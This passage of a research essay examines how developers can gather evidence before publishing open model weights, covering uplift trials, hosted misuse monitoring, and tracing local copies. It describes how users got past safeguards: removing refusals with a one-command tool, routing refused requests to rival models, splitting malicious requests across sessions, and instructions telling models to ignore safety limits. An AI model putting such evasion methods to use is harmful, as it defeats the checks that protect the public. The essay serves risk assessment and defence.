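The result also depends on how the developer tests the existing model. Suppose that in the second case the developer retrains only its own model, and the existing one scores 50 as shipped. The new model then appears to add 12 points, so the developer would withhold it under the comparison rule. Wallace and colleagues retrained only gpt-oss and acknowledge that they underestimated the worst case for the other models. This error was on the cautious side because it made gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous. A developer that compared its own model as shipped with a retrained rival would make its own model look relatively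 less dangerous.

Wallace and colleagues emphasized the comparison with existing models more than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do little to intervene after publishing the weights. Thinking Machines mainly relied on this comparison for Inkling, but said that finding no advance in dangerous capability was not sufficient by itself. It also considered whether the models made harmful capabilities easier to use. Ease of use matters because a model can make existing capabilities available to more people without raising the highest score. Inkling-Small, for example, scored higher than Inkling on several coding tests, and its compressed version needs at least 180 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 600.

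An absolute limit keeps small increases in risk from adding up over successive releases, a problem that Wallace and colleagues themselves warn about. Tse and colleagues adopt "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" that give early warning. A developer can plan around these lines because they don't move when a competitor publishes. But the developer has to know where danger begins, which is harder to measure than whether one model outscores another.

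OpenAI applied both standards to gpt-oss and reached the same answer with each, so the case doesn't show which one OpenAI would have followed if they had conflicted. The published reasoning for Inkling is almost entirely comparative.

A developer should report both results and decide before the study which one it will follow if they conflict. An absolute limit is safer when no comparable weights are public, because releasing the weights could then create the danger. If the developer wants to exceed the limit because a rival already has, it should first retrain the rival's model with equal effort.

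### Who commissions the study and who publishes it

In both cases, the company that wanted to release the model also commissioned the study, decided what the result meant and published the account. This has practical advantages, since only the developer has the weights before release, and OpenAI could use its best training methods, which an outside tester might not have matched. But the developer benefits if the model passes, and it controls what readers learn about the study.

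A developer whose model fails one of these studies may withhold the model and publish nothing, so the published studies can all be passes even if failures are common. Two published passes are therefore weak evidence of how often models fail. Developers could reduce this bias by agreeing in advance to publish the result whether or not they release the model, although some details of a failure would be too dangerous to publish.

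Outsiders can run their own studies once the weights are public, but by then the developer can no longer act on what they find. A hosted fine-tuning stage lets them run these studies earlier. Thinking Machines notes that fine-tuning lets researchers study the upper limit of a model's dangerous capabilities, and a developer could give vetted teams fine-tuning access while it still holds the weights. The teams would need permission to train the model for harm in secure conditions, enough computing power to match the attacker they have described, and the right to publish without the developer's approval.

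## Trials that measure what people can do with a model

Retraining studies measure what skilled testers can get out of a model, but the person a developer worries about may be a beginner typing questions into it. A randomised uplift trial measures uplift, the increase in such a person's success at a harmful task that comes from using the model. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the model or only ordinary tools such as web search, then compare how many in each group succeed. Because chance decides who gets the model, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the model.

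Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use a proxy task, which is harmless but needs similar skills. They also can't recruit real attackers, so the volunteers are stand-ins. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such trials or were running one. One interviewee warned that a trial covers only some of the routes to a harmful result, so finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others.

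### 153 novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests.

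The participants worked alone over 39 four-hour sessions on tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. Staff told them the goals but not the methods, and the people who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%) completed them.

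Nine successes in total are too few to show whether language models helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the language-model group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true rate were exactly 6.6%, the true rate with language models could be anywhere from about 2% to 17%.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five of the trial's tasks in a Bayesian analysis that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to the models multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, a loss of about a quarter, to 2.62, so it includes no effect. They put the probability of at least some benefit at about 86%.

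The models also seemed to help modestly on other measures. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 69% of its members successfully grew cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. For the DNA task, however, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Participants who used them submitted their first requests for materials sooner but chose the right materials about as often as everyone else.

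### How many people a trial needs

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. Other illustrative rates give very different answers:

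| Success without the model | Success with the model | People per group, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 46 |
| 5% | 15% | 140 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 8% | 10% | 3,200 |

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 19% without the models and 40% with them. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have been enough. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists before the results came out, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median predictions were also too high, at 12% without the models and 27% with them, and virologists overestimated the most.

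At the observed success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has that effect and a 90% chance that it has no effect. If a trial with 36% power detects no effect, the developer's 10% estimate should fall only to about 7%.

The forecasters were about as cautious. After learning the result, 30 of the 65 who answered a second survey left their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 unchanged, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters what their estimate would be if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 5% without language models and 25% with them. The median then rose to 0.7%. By the formula above, a trial of the same size would have about a 95%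 chance of detecting a difference that large. A trial with 150 people can therefore give a developer a good reason to stop, but a much weaker reason to go ahead.

Publishing weights is a go/no-go decision, and a developer that cites a trial in support of it needs to know how large an effect the trial could have missed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, recommends that developers state this, especially when the sample is small. Some researchers think trials shouldn't aim for statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), an account of a pilot study, argues that uplift studies don't currently feed into go/no-go decisions, so they should describe in detail how novices work with AI and react to errors. Such descriptions can help a developer design safeguards for a hosted model, but they don't show how large an effect a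 trial could have missed.

### What that costs in money and time

In a personal account published by METR (2026), one of the laboratory trial's organisers puts the cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that average, a trial with 860 participants would cost nearly $11 million, though the real figure should be lower because most of the costs were fixed. The organiser considers staff a bigger obstacle than money, because preparing and running the trial took four people more than a year.

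Time is a harder constraint for a staged release. A laboratory that takes 153 people at a time would need six eight-week rounds, or about 11 months, to test 860 people. That is longer than the best closed models' current lead over open-weight models. Several laboratories could work in parallel, but each would need equipment and trained staff.

The choice of comparison group can make the required sample much larger. To measure marginal risk, a developer would give the comparison group the best existing open model. Suppose that model raises success from 5% to 8% and the new one would raise it to 10%. Detecting the difference between 8% and 10% would take about 3,200 people per group, and the same laboratory would need more than six years to test them. A laboratory trial can show whether a model is much more useful than a search engine, but in practice it can't measure a small marginal risk.

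### Persuasion, where every conversation counts

Trials are much easier to run when the outcome is quick to measure and every participant provides a useful result. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In three of the study's four experiments, participants rated a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The conversations typically took 14 minutes.

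AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 6.1. The researchers got that precision with only about 1,000 debater conversations. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

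This study compares AI acting alone with skilled people acting alone, so it doesn't measure how much a model helps its user. It is still relevant to misuse because it shows that a propagandist or scammer could replace skilled staff with a model.

The results also appeared quickly. The conversations, with models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, ended in May 2026, and the study came out in June. But an outcome that can be measured quickly may not be the one that matters. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect an effect on donations. A developer deciding in June would have known that AI was the better persuader, but not that most of its effect on opinions would be gone by September.

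When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against it. Downloaded copies wouldn't have these limits, so a trial meant to inform a decision about releasing the weights should test the model without them.

### Trials with newer models

The results of cyber trials can go out of date quickly. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial, commissioned by the AI Security Institute, in which 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Sperisen and colleagues, also at RAND, report that the organisation's uplift study found no statistically significant benefit and that participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with AI. Yet by June 2026 they had concluded that AI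 agents available in April gave many more people access to offensive cyber capabilities, including people without special expertise. These agents do much of the work themselves, so a trial of people chatting with a model may not measure the main change.

Competitions provide larger samples within days. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on a 72-hour contest in which 73% of 120 teams using AI agents completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. The AI teams' lead was largest among lower-ranked teams. But teams chose whether to use AI, so some of the difference may come from other differences between the two groups.

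Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the biology laboratory trial with 2026 models. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected a success rate of about 7% with language models in such a repeat, but they had misjudged the first trial.

### How old the evidence is when it arrives

Hong and colleagues published their paper on 18 February 2026, six months after the last session. That month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The models also changed during the trial, when participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The 5.2% figure therefore doesn't describe any single model. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees had a related problem when a provider updated a model and the researchers lost access to the version they had planned to test.

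Testing the exact version that will be published avoids part of this problem, but people will get better at using it and will build tools around it. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with language models never uploaded an image to ask what had gone wrong. A trial with today's novices may therefore underestimate what novices will do with the same weights two years later.

### Getting an answer before the decision

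A standing panel would save much of the preparation for each trial. The organiser's account on METR's site proposes running trials about every six months, or one continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models come out. The proposal explicitly excludes releases that can't be rolled back, because it relies on tightening safeguards after a bad result. For model weights, each trial would have to finish before publication. For example, a trial with two weeks of training, eight in the laboratory and four of analysis would fit into a four-month stage if the laboratory and staff were already in place. Each trial would need new novices, because people who have done the tasks once are no longer beginners.

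Trials with shorter tasks are quicker to run but can give a different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some with a time limit of up to 13 hours. Those with language models, also mostly from mid-2025, were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The estimate from the laboratory was 1.42. The measures differ, but the gap suggests that much of the help with written problems doesn't carry over to laboratory work. A developer could screen models with computer tasks first and reserve laboratory trials for those that do well. This won't avoid many laboratory trials, though, if models from 2025 already pass the screen easily.

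Counting completed steps is a better shortcut because it uses the real task and produces data even when almost nobody finishes. It works best if the developer names the hardest steps in advance and gives them the most weight.

A hosted stage is a good time to run a trial because the developer can hold the model version fixed. It can give participants access to a copy with refusals removed, or to one already made more dangerous in an adversarial fine-tuning study. It can also assign early access by lottery, which turns a phased launch into a large, cheap experiment. Paskov and colleagues report a similar suggestion from one of their interviewees. A lottery would work for studying legitimate tasks, such as finding flaws in one's own software, but the developer would rarely learn whether a harmful project had succeeded elsewhere.

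Once the weights are public, anyone in the comparison group can download the model at home. Four of the 76 people in the laboratory trial's internet group admitted occasionally using AI tools, despite a ban and blocked websites. Before releasing the weights, the developer can at least keep the model being tested away from the comparison group.

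## Watching hosted use before the weights are published

Trials and retraining studies show what people could do with a model. A developer has to watch people use the model to learn what they try to do when nobody has set them a task, and it can see the most of this use while it hosts the full model and keeps the weights private.

### What the developer can record

A developer can record users' prompts, the model's replies, its tool calls (the commands it sends to other software) and details of the accounts involved. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and shows what such records can contain. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so these cases illustrate hosted monitoring in general rather than a staged release.

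| Record | Example from Anthropic | What it suggests about local use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | A user had Claude write a whole grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour | Anyone with the same model's weights could get at least this much help |
| Tool calls | A group linked to Russian espionage had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it | The method doesn't depend on the developer's servers |
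| Accounts and network addresses | Logins for one account came through proxies shared with a banned account farm | Some people want the model enough to hide who they are, but local users leave the developer no such trail |

A developer needs to keep records and compare them across accounts, because fraud can look harmless in a single record. A China-based studio used Claude to run the fake profiles on a network of dating apps, and in two weeks of April 2026 it used more than 4,700 of them to talk to at least 25,000 people. Each exchange read like ordinary role-play, so a developer that screens prompts one at a time would miss this kind of fraud.

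### What monitoring found in biology

As far as it knows, Anthropic was the first company to publish evidence that people might be misusing its platform for biological weapons development. Its report contains five cases of work that could support such development, but does not claim that the scientists involved intended harm.

The first case began in May 2026, when a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned for a military institute, would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

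In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. Filters on the stronger models limited this work to two weaker ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judged their help mainly clerical.

The filters didn't stop the other three. One was the orthopoxvirus application, whose stated aim was to weaken the virus. The remaining two concerned venoms and toxins. They went ahead largely without interference because Anthropic had designed its filter to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop specialists working on new compounds.

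Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for harm. This is the closest the biology findings come to a systematic count, but readers can't calculate a rate from it without the number of accounts or requests searched. They can't calculate one from the case studies either, because Anthropic chose those for being notable and new.

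Successive reports are more useful for tracking how attackers' methods change. In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out cyberattacks with little human involvement. By September 2026 it had seen the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, including individuals. A developer planning to publish a capable model could reasonably expect attackers to use it this way from the first day.

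### Why the count comes out low

The controls that make hosted use safer also discourage the misuse a developer wants to count. People who fear a ban may never try, and people whose requests the model refuses may go elsewhere.

The chikungunya investigation shows this happening. The platform's operator built a system that identified requests Claude would refuse and sent them to a competitor's model. Later, the operator added an automatic test that failed if a biology request of this kind reached Claude. A drop in dangerous requests to Claude would therefore have been partly due to their moving to another company's servers. If a developer published weights whose refusals anyone could remove, such requests might move to its own model instead.

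The operator regained access within days of Anthropic's first round of bans, and Anthropic learned about the added test only because it was still watching. Banning an account protects people but also ends the record of how that account is used, so a developer should decide beforehand which kinds of misuse it will stop at once and which it can safely observe for longer.

Other misuse is harder to see. The same platform used a zero-data-retention service, under which the provider doesn't keep the content of requests, and its customers could still reach Claude through it after the bans. An Iranian malware developer split projects into small pieces. Claude refused nine out of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer sent the pieces in separate sessions.

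Because of these biases, a developer may also see a larger share of the careless misusers than of the capable ones, who pose more risk of the worst harms. Anthropic points out that users who openly state a harmful purpose are often unsophisticated, while more skilled users make each request look legitimate.

Counts of misuse can also be low during a staged release because someone who expects to download the weights in a few weeks has little reason to risk exposure now. Nobody seems to have measured how many misusers wait, but some already use local models to avoid depending on a provider. One Claude user built a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service that ran on local models, so banning the user's account did not affect the finished system.

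The combined effect can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people would misuse a model if they had its weights. Half of them wait for the weights to be published. Of the other 100, 60 give up because of refusals or fear of a ban, and 20 use services that keep no content. The developer recognises a quarter of the remaining 20 and records five cases. It would also record five if there were only ten misusers, none of them waited or gave up, and it recognised half, so it can't distinguish the two situations from the count alone.

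Hosted use can also overstate later local use, because large models need expensive hardware and some people who misuse a hosted model would not set up their own copy. But other companies can host published weights with less monitoring or none, so a developer shouldn't rely on hardware costs to limit misuse.

A developer can reduce some of these biases. It can count refused attempts as well as successful ones, and check whether the same account rewords the request, splits it up or leaves. For less serious harms, it could relax refusals for some randomly chosen accounts and see how many more attempts they make. It is harder to correct for people who wait for the weights. A developer could avoid announcing a publication date, or leave open whether it will publish at all, but legitimate users want a predictable schedule.

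### Which findings carry over

People who download the weights can use any capability that someone demonstrated on the hosted model, provided that the published version is the same and they have equivalent tools. If one user gets the hosted model to complete a dangerous task, the developer knows that the task is possible without having to estimate how many other people tried.

Methods carry over too, except those for getting past the host. People running a model locally don't need false accounts or proxies, but they may still combine several models that each do a different job, or use agents that rebuild malware.

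A high rate of misuse on the hosted model is more informative than a low one. If many people misuse the model despite the risk of a ban, removing that risk is unlikely to discourage them. A low rate doesn't predict low misuse after publication, because it depends on controls that publication removes, and some people may be waiting for the weights before they misuse the model.

Hosted monitoring is therefore better for finding reasons to stop than reasons to proceed. It can still support publication indirectly, because the developer can commission a test of the methods it has seen, using a version of the model with refusals removed, to learn how much those methods can achieve.

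### Letting users retrain the hosted model

Hosted fine-tuning lets users do more of what they could do with the weights, and the developer can store the users' training data and code along with the resulting model.

A user's training data can reveal more than a prompt because it takes effort to collect and shows what the user wants the model to become. The developer can also measure the model's dangerous capabilities before and after training on that data. Since the same data would work on downloaded weights, any gain is directly relevant to the decision to publish them. These records could also help show whether obtaining suitable data is a serious obstacle to harmful fine-tuning, a question that Casper and colleagues leave open.

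Ordinary fine-tuning services try to block harmful data, which gives malicious users a reason to disguise it, and reliably detecting disguised data is an unsolved problem. Casper and colleagues argue that if a developer staging a release leaves the data unrestricted, malicious users will have little or no reason to hide what they are doing.

I think this is right about filtering but too optimistic about behaviour. Users may still disguise the data to avoid being banned or reported to the police. The argument holds fully only if users believe that nothing will happen to them, and a developer can't promise that for serious crimes. Unrestricted data also doesn't cover people who would rather wait for the weights.

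The hosted stage can itself cause harm. A misuser gets a model trained for their purpose. Even after the developer revokes access, they keep any malware or instructions the model produced. They also learn which training data works and can use it again once the weights are public.

Several limits could reduce this harm:

- The developer checks users' identities and caps how much each can train and query a model.
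- The retrained model runs without internet access, so that it can't attack anything directly.
- The developer accepts any training data but screens what the retrained model produces, and blocks help with mass-casualty weapons.
- Staff review the most dangerous training jobs before the user can query the result.

Each limit gives misusers some reason to hide again, so the developer has to decide which kinds of misuse are worth the risk of observing under realistic conditions. Spam and minor fraud may be. For biological weapons, a commissioned study could produce the evidence in secure conditions, which would be better than letting a stranger train the model and waiting to see what happens.

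### Mistral Large 4, October 2026

The French company Mistral recently hosted a model before publishing its weights. On 6 October 2026, it opened a public preview of Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, on its own servers. It charged half price for two weeks and said open weights were "coming soon". Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions* (Le Chonk is the model's nickname) reported that the company planned to publish the weights on 27 October. Mistral released them on 29 October, according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*.

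Safety was a stated reason for the interval. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported that the weights would follow once security tests were complete. Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami* reported that those tests relied on selected cybersecurity firms, vetted partners and public bodies, which got the same model with reduced moderation and extended cyber capabilities. The public preview, with its introductory discount, looks more like a product launch that coincided with the tests than a part of them.

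The preview did produce independent measurements within days. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested the hosted model, and Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reported the results. Large 4 scored 50 on an index of cyber capability, against 56 for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, whose weights were already public. Large 4 did slightly better on one component, reproducing a real software flaw and then fixing it, where it scored 82% and Xiaomi's model 79%. These scores suggest that publishing Large 4's weights would add little to overall cyber risk, and they don't depend on whether anyone tried to misuse the model during the preview.

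Three weeks is also long enough to notice misuse on a large scale. The dating network sent about 2.4 million messages through Claude in two weeks. Slower projects are harder to catch in that time. A group of Russian freelancers whom Anthropic caught developing software for attack drones had created their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026, but began that work only in mid-May. They used eight of their nine accounts only for ordinary freelance jobs. Anyone planning to misuse Large 4 also knew roughly when the weights would be published, so they lost very little by waiting.

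Neither CNA nor news.at's *Mistral Large 4* mentions a count of misuse during the preview or a result that would have stopped the release. Mistral may have privately decided what would stop it, but it had publicly promised the weights by the end of the month. It acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier and said it had adapted the safeguards to address this. By Mistral's own measurement, the published model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but that figure no longer applies once someone removes the refusals.

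The model also changed during the stage. ITPro quotes Mistral as saying that the training run behind the preview was "still in flight", and CNA reports that the published version was an upgrade, improved after testing by governments and companies. The scores from early October therefore describe a somewhat weaker model than the one people can now download. A developer can avoid this problem by finishing training before the hosted stage begins.

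## What can be seen once people run the weights themselves

Once Mistral published Large 4, anyone could use the model without appearing in the company's logs, so evidence about local use has to come from traces that people leave elsewhere. The key quantity for a staged release is the detection probability, the chance that somebody notices a given act of misuse and traces it to the released model before the next decision. If a bank reports a convincing phishing email but nobody can tell which model wrote it, the report can't count against any particular release.

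### Downloads and public copies

Download counts are easy to get but reveal little about how much a model is used, and even a perfect count wouldn't show what people did with it. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, where any request for a model's files counts as a download. Bots and automated software tests inflate the total, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of customers adds only one download. The total also leaves out copies downloaded from other sites. *Economies of Open Intelligence* used Hugging Face's internal records, which remove duplicates and are more precise than its public figures.

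Modified copies are more informative, because their makers often describe what they changed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. It found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies. On GitHub, it found 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models, and classified 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious. The code often includes the model's name, which links a harmful purpose to a particular release, but it doesn't show whether anyone used the application against a victim.

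Developers should expect a copy without refusals to appear soon after they publish any popular model, so such a copy is weak evidence of danger. Removing refusals took some expertise until late 2025, when a tool called Heretic reduced the work to a single command. The number of new original models without refusals then rose from about 89 a month to 338, and one person used the tool on 72 model families in 79 days. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) distinguishes training that only removes refusals from training on toxic data to make a model better at producing malicious content. A rise in models trained on toxic data for this purpose would be more worrying.

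These searches miss private copies and can miss public ones with uninformative names. Public copies also disappear: an account called Triangle104 had published 936 of the compressed copies, but its profile and models were gone from Hugging Face by the time 10a Labs published its report. A developer that wants to compare one stage with the next should save its own snapshots, because a falling count may only mean that pages have gone offline.

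### Servers left open to the internet

Some people run models on servers that anyone can reach, so researchers can check which models are installed. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, accepts requests only from the user's own machine by default, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that the security companies SentinelOne and Censys found 175,108 publicly reachable Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. The Hacker News (2026) puts China's share at a little over 30%.

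The scan recorded which models each server offered, their size and compression, and whether they could operate other software. About 48% of servers had models that could. At least 201 servers displayed standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety limits. The scan did not record what people asked the models to do.

Nobody knows what share of local use these servers represent, because closed servers can't be observed. The sample is also skewed because it excludes anyone who keeps Ollama's default setting. An attacker can use a stranger's open server for free, and the activity is then traced to the server's owner. The researchers could not classify the networks behind 16% to 19% of servers, depending on the method.

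Repeated scans could still show how fast a new model spreads and how long people keep running it. The developer should concentrate on servers that stay online, because 13% of the servers in the study appeared more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76% of the observations, while 36% appeared only once.

### Identifying a copy from its weights

An uploader can hide where a modified model came from, but researchers can compare its weights with those of the suspected parent. Casper and colleagues report that testing whether two models were trained independently takes little computation. Mapping a whole platform takes far more. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face in February 2026. Comparing every pair would take about 3.6 trillion tests, whereas a developer looking only for copies of its own model would need at most 2.7 million.

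Current methods don't work well on models merged from several parents, small models trained on a larger one's outputs, or copies that someone has deliberately disguised. They also usually require the weights, which a criminal has no reason to upload. The UK AI Security Institute compares these techniques to fingerprinting in criminal forensics. They could identify the model on a computer police had already seized, but they wouldn't help police find the computer. The institute thinks the main barrier to using them is getting distribution platforms to build them in.

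### Watermarks

Investigators are more likely to have a text or image than the weights of the model that made it. A watermark in the output is meant to help them identify the model. In one approach, software makes the model favor a secret half of its vocabulary as it chooses each word, and the developer later checks whether a text contains more words from that half than would be expected by chance.

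Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that ordinary text draws 50% of its words from the secret half and watermarked text draws 60%. To keep false alarms rare, the developer requires a result four standard deviations above 50%, which chance alone would produce about once in 30,000 texts. On average, it would need about 400 words:

n = (4 × 0.5 / 0.10)² = 400

If later changes to the model weaken the effect so that only 52% of the words come from the secret half, detection would need about 10,000 words. A phishing email is too short in either case.

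Someone running the model locally can switch off software that adds a watermark. Researchers have therefore tried to train watermarks into the weights, but Casper and colleagues report that current ones can become undetectable after fine-tuning, merging, pruning (deleting parts of the model) or quantisation (storing each weight with fewer bits). Many people quantise a model just to fit it in their machine's memory, and 72% of the formats observed in the scan of open servers used 4-bit compression. A watermark that quantisation makes undetectable would be lost in much local use even if nobody tried to remove it.

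Some developers instead train a secret response into the model or add a pattern to the weights. These marks help identify a copy that someone can query or inspect, but they don't help trace a lone email to the model.

### Companies that host other developers' models

Many users of open-weight models pay a company to run them. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues found in *State of AI* (2025) that open models handled about a third of the tokens on OpenRouter, which passes requests to more than 60 providers, by late 2025. One version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about 33.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week after its release, according to the safety group Fangcun AI, cited in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

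OpenRouter's records show exactly which model was used, but the study had no access to what people wrote. It used records such as the time and length of each request, and topic labels that OpenRouter produced for about 0.25% of prompts. The labelling software reads at most the first 1,000 characters and assigns topics such as programming, translation or role-play. It wasn't designed to find misuse, and a request for malware might count as programming.

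A company that runs a model for its customers could monitor their requests much as a developer does during a hosted stage. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* recommends that such companies do this and enforce their terms of service. But someone who wants to misuse the model can look for a company that keeps no records.

### Why large models are easier to watch

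The larger a model is, the fewer people can run it without a company's help. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. At the same precision, a trillion-parameter model like Large 4 takes up about 500 gigabytes, so it needs at least seven server chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. This is a problem for a release staged by size, because the smallest models, which are published first, are also the hardest to monitor. A lack of reported misuse may then be due more to where people run the models than to how they use them.

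For the largest models, cloud companies could observe some of the use, but how much depends on what they sell. A company that sells a model's answers handles every prompt. One that rents out machines may know only who paid, how many chips they used and for how long, and its customers expect it not to inspect what they run. Neither can observe a group that runs the model on its own servers. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, who are also the most likely to have their own hardware.

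### What hosting companies could report

Before publishing the weights, a developer could ask the main hosting companies to report regularly on the model. A useful report would say how many requests the company received, how many it screened, how many accounts it closed and for what kind of misuse. As with Anthropic's own searches, the developer needs the number screened to calculate a rate. Partnership on AI suggests that hosts publish such totals and contribute anonymised cases to shared incident databases. Hosts would need a faster way to report serious cases to the developer and, where appropriate, the police.

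OpenRouter's labelling system protects privacy by processing prompts in temporary memory and passing on only totals for each category. However, it covers only users who agree to share data in return for a discount, and people planning serious misuse are unlikely to agree. Screening for dangerous requests would have to cover all users, and the host would have to disclose this in its terms.

A host's chance of catching misuse also depends on the share of requests it screens. Suppose an account sends 200 harmful requests and the classifier recognises every one it checks. If the host screens a random 0.25% of requests, it has about a 39% chance of catching at least one. At 2.5%, the chance is over 99%. Screening more requests means examining more private text, much of it from hospitals, law firms and other customers with good reasons to keep it confidential. A host can avoid storing ordinary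 prompts, but human reviewers need to see the text of a flagged request to judge it. Very small totals could also identify a customer, so hosts may need to combine categories before sharing totals.

A developer could make reporting a condition of the model's licence. This would bind companies that want to stay on good terms with the developer, but Partnership on AI points out that licence restrictions are difficult to enforce and may push users towards models without such restrictions.

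### Incident databases, police and hotlines

Reports of actual harm can reveal harm caused by people who never use a hosted service. But several things have to happen before a report can inform a release decision. Suppose, for illustration, that victims report half of all incidents, investigators suspect AI in 40% of those, they identify the model in 20% of the cases where they suspect AI, and a quarter of those findings reach the developer in time. Multiplying these rates gives a 1% chance that the developer learns of an incident in time.

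Incident databases come at the end of this process and collect cases that somebody has already noticed. Partnership on AI notes that these databases depend on people knowing they exist and being willing to report. They help a developer find cases but rarely supply missing evidence about which model was responsible.

Police can link a model to a crime much more firmly if they seize a computer with the model and its chat history on it, but an investigation may take longer than the release stage. Security companies can identify a model if malware contains its name or sends it requests, but an attacker who used the model only to write the code may leave no such clue.

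Hotlines that receive reports of illegal material can find patterns across many cases. Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation among others, say that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is strong evidence about a class of models, but a developer can't use it to determine whether people misused its latest release in the past three months.

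Hosted services occasionally reveal misuse of locally run models too. Anthropic learned of the Malian surveillance platform because its builder had also used Claude. Someone who did all the work locally would not have appeared in Anthropic's records.

### Letting people run only part of the model

A developer could still see some local use by adding a stage in which users run the model on their own hardware but need something from the developer to do so. Casper and colleagues discuss three ways of doing this. None is a full release of the weights, so each would come before one.

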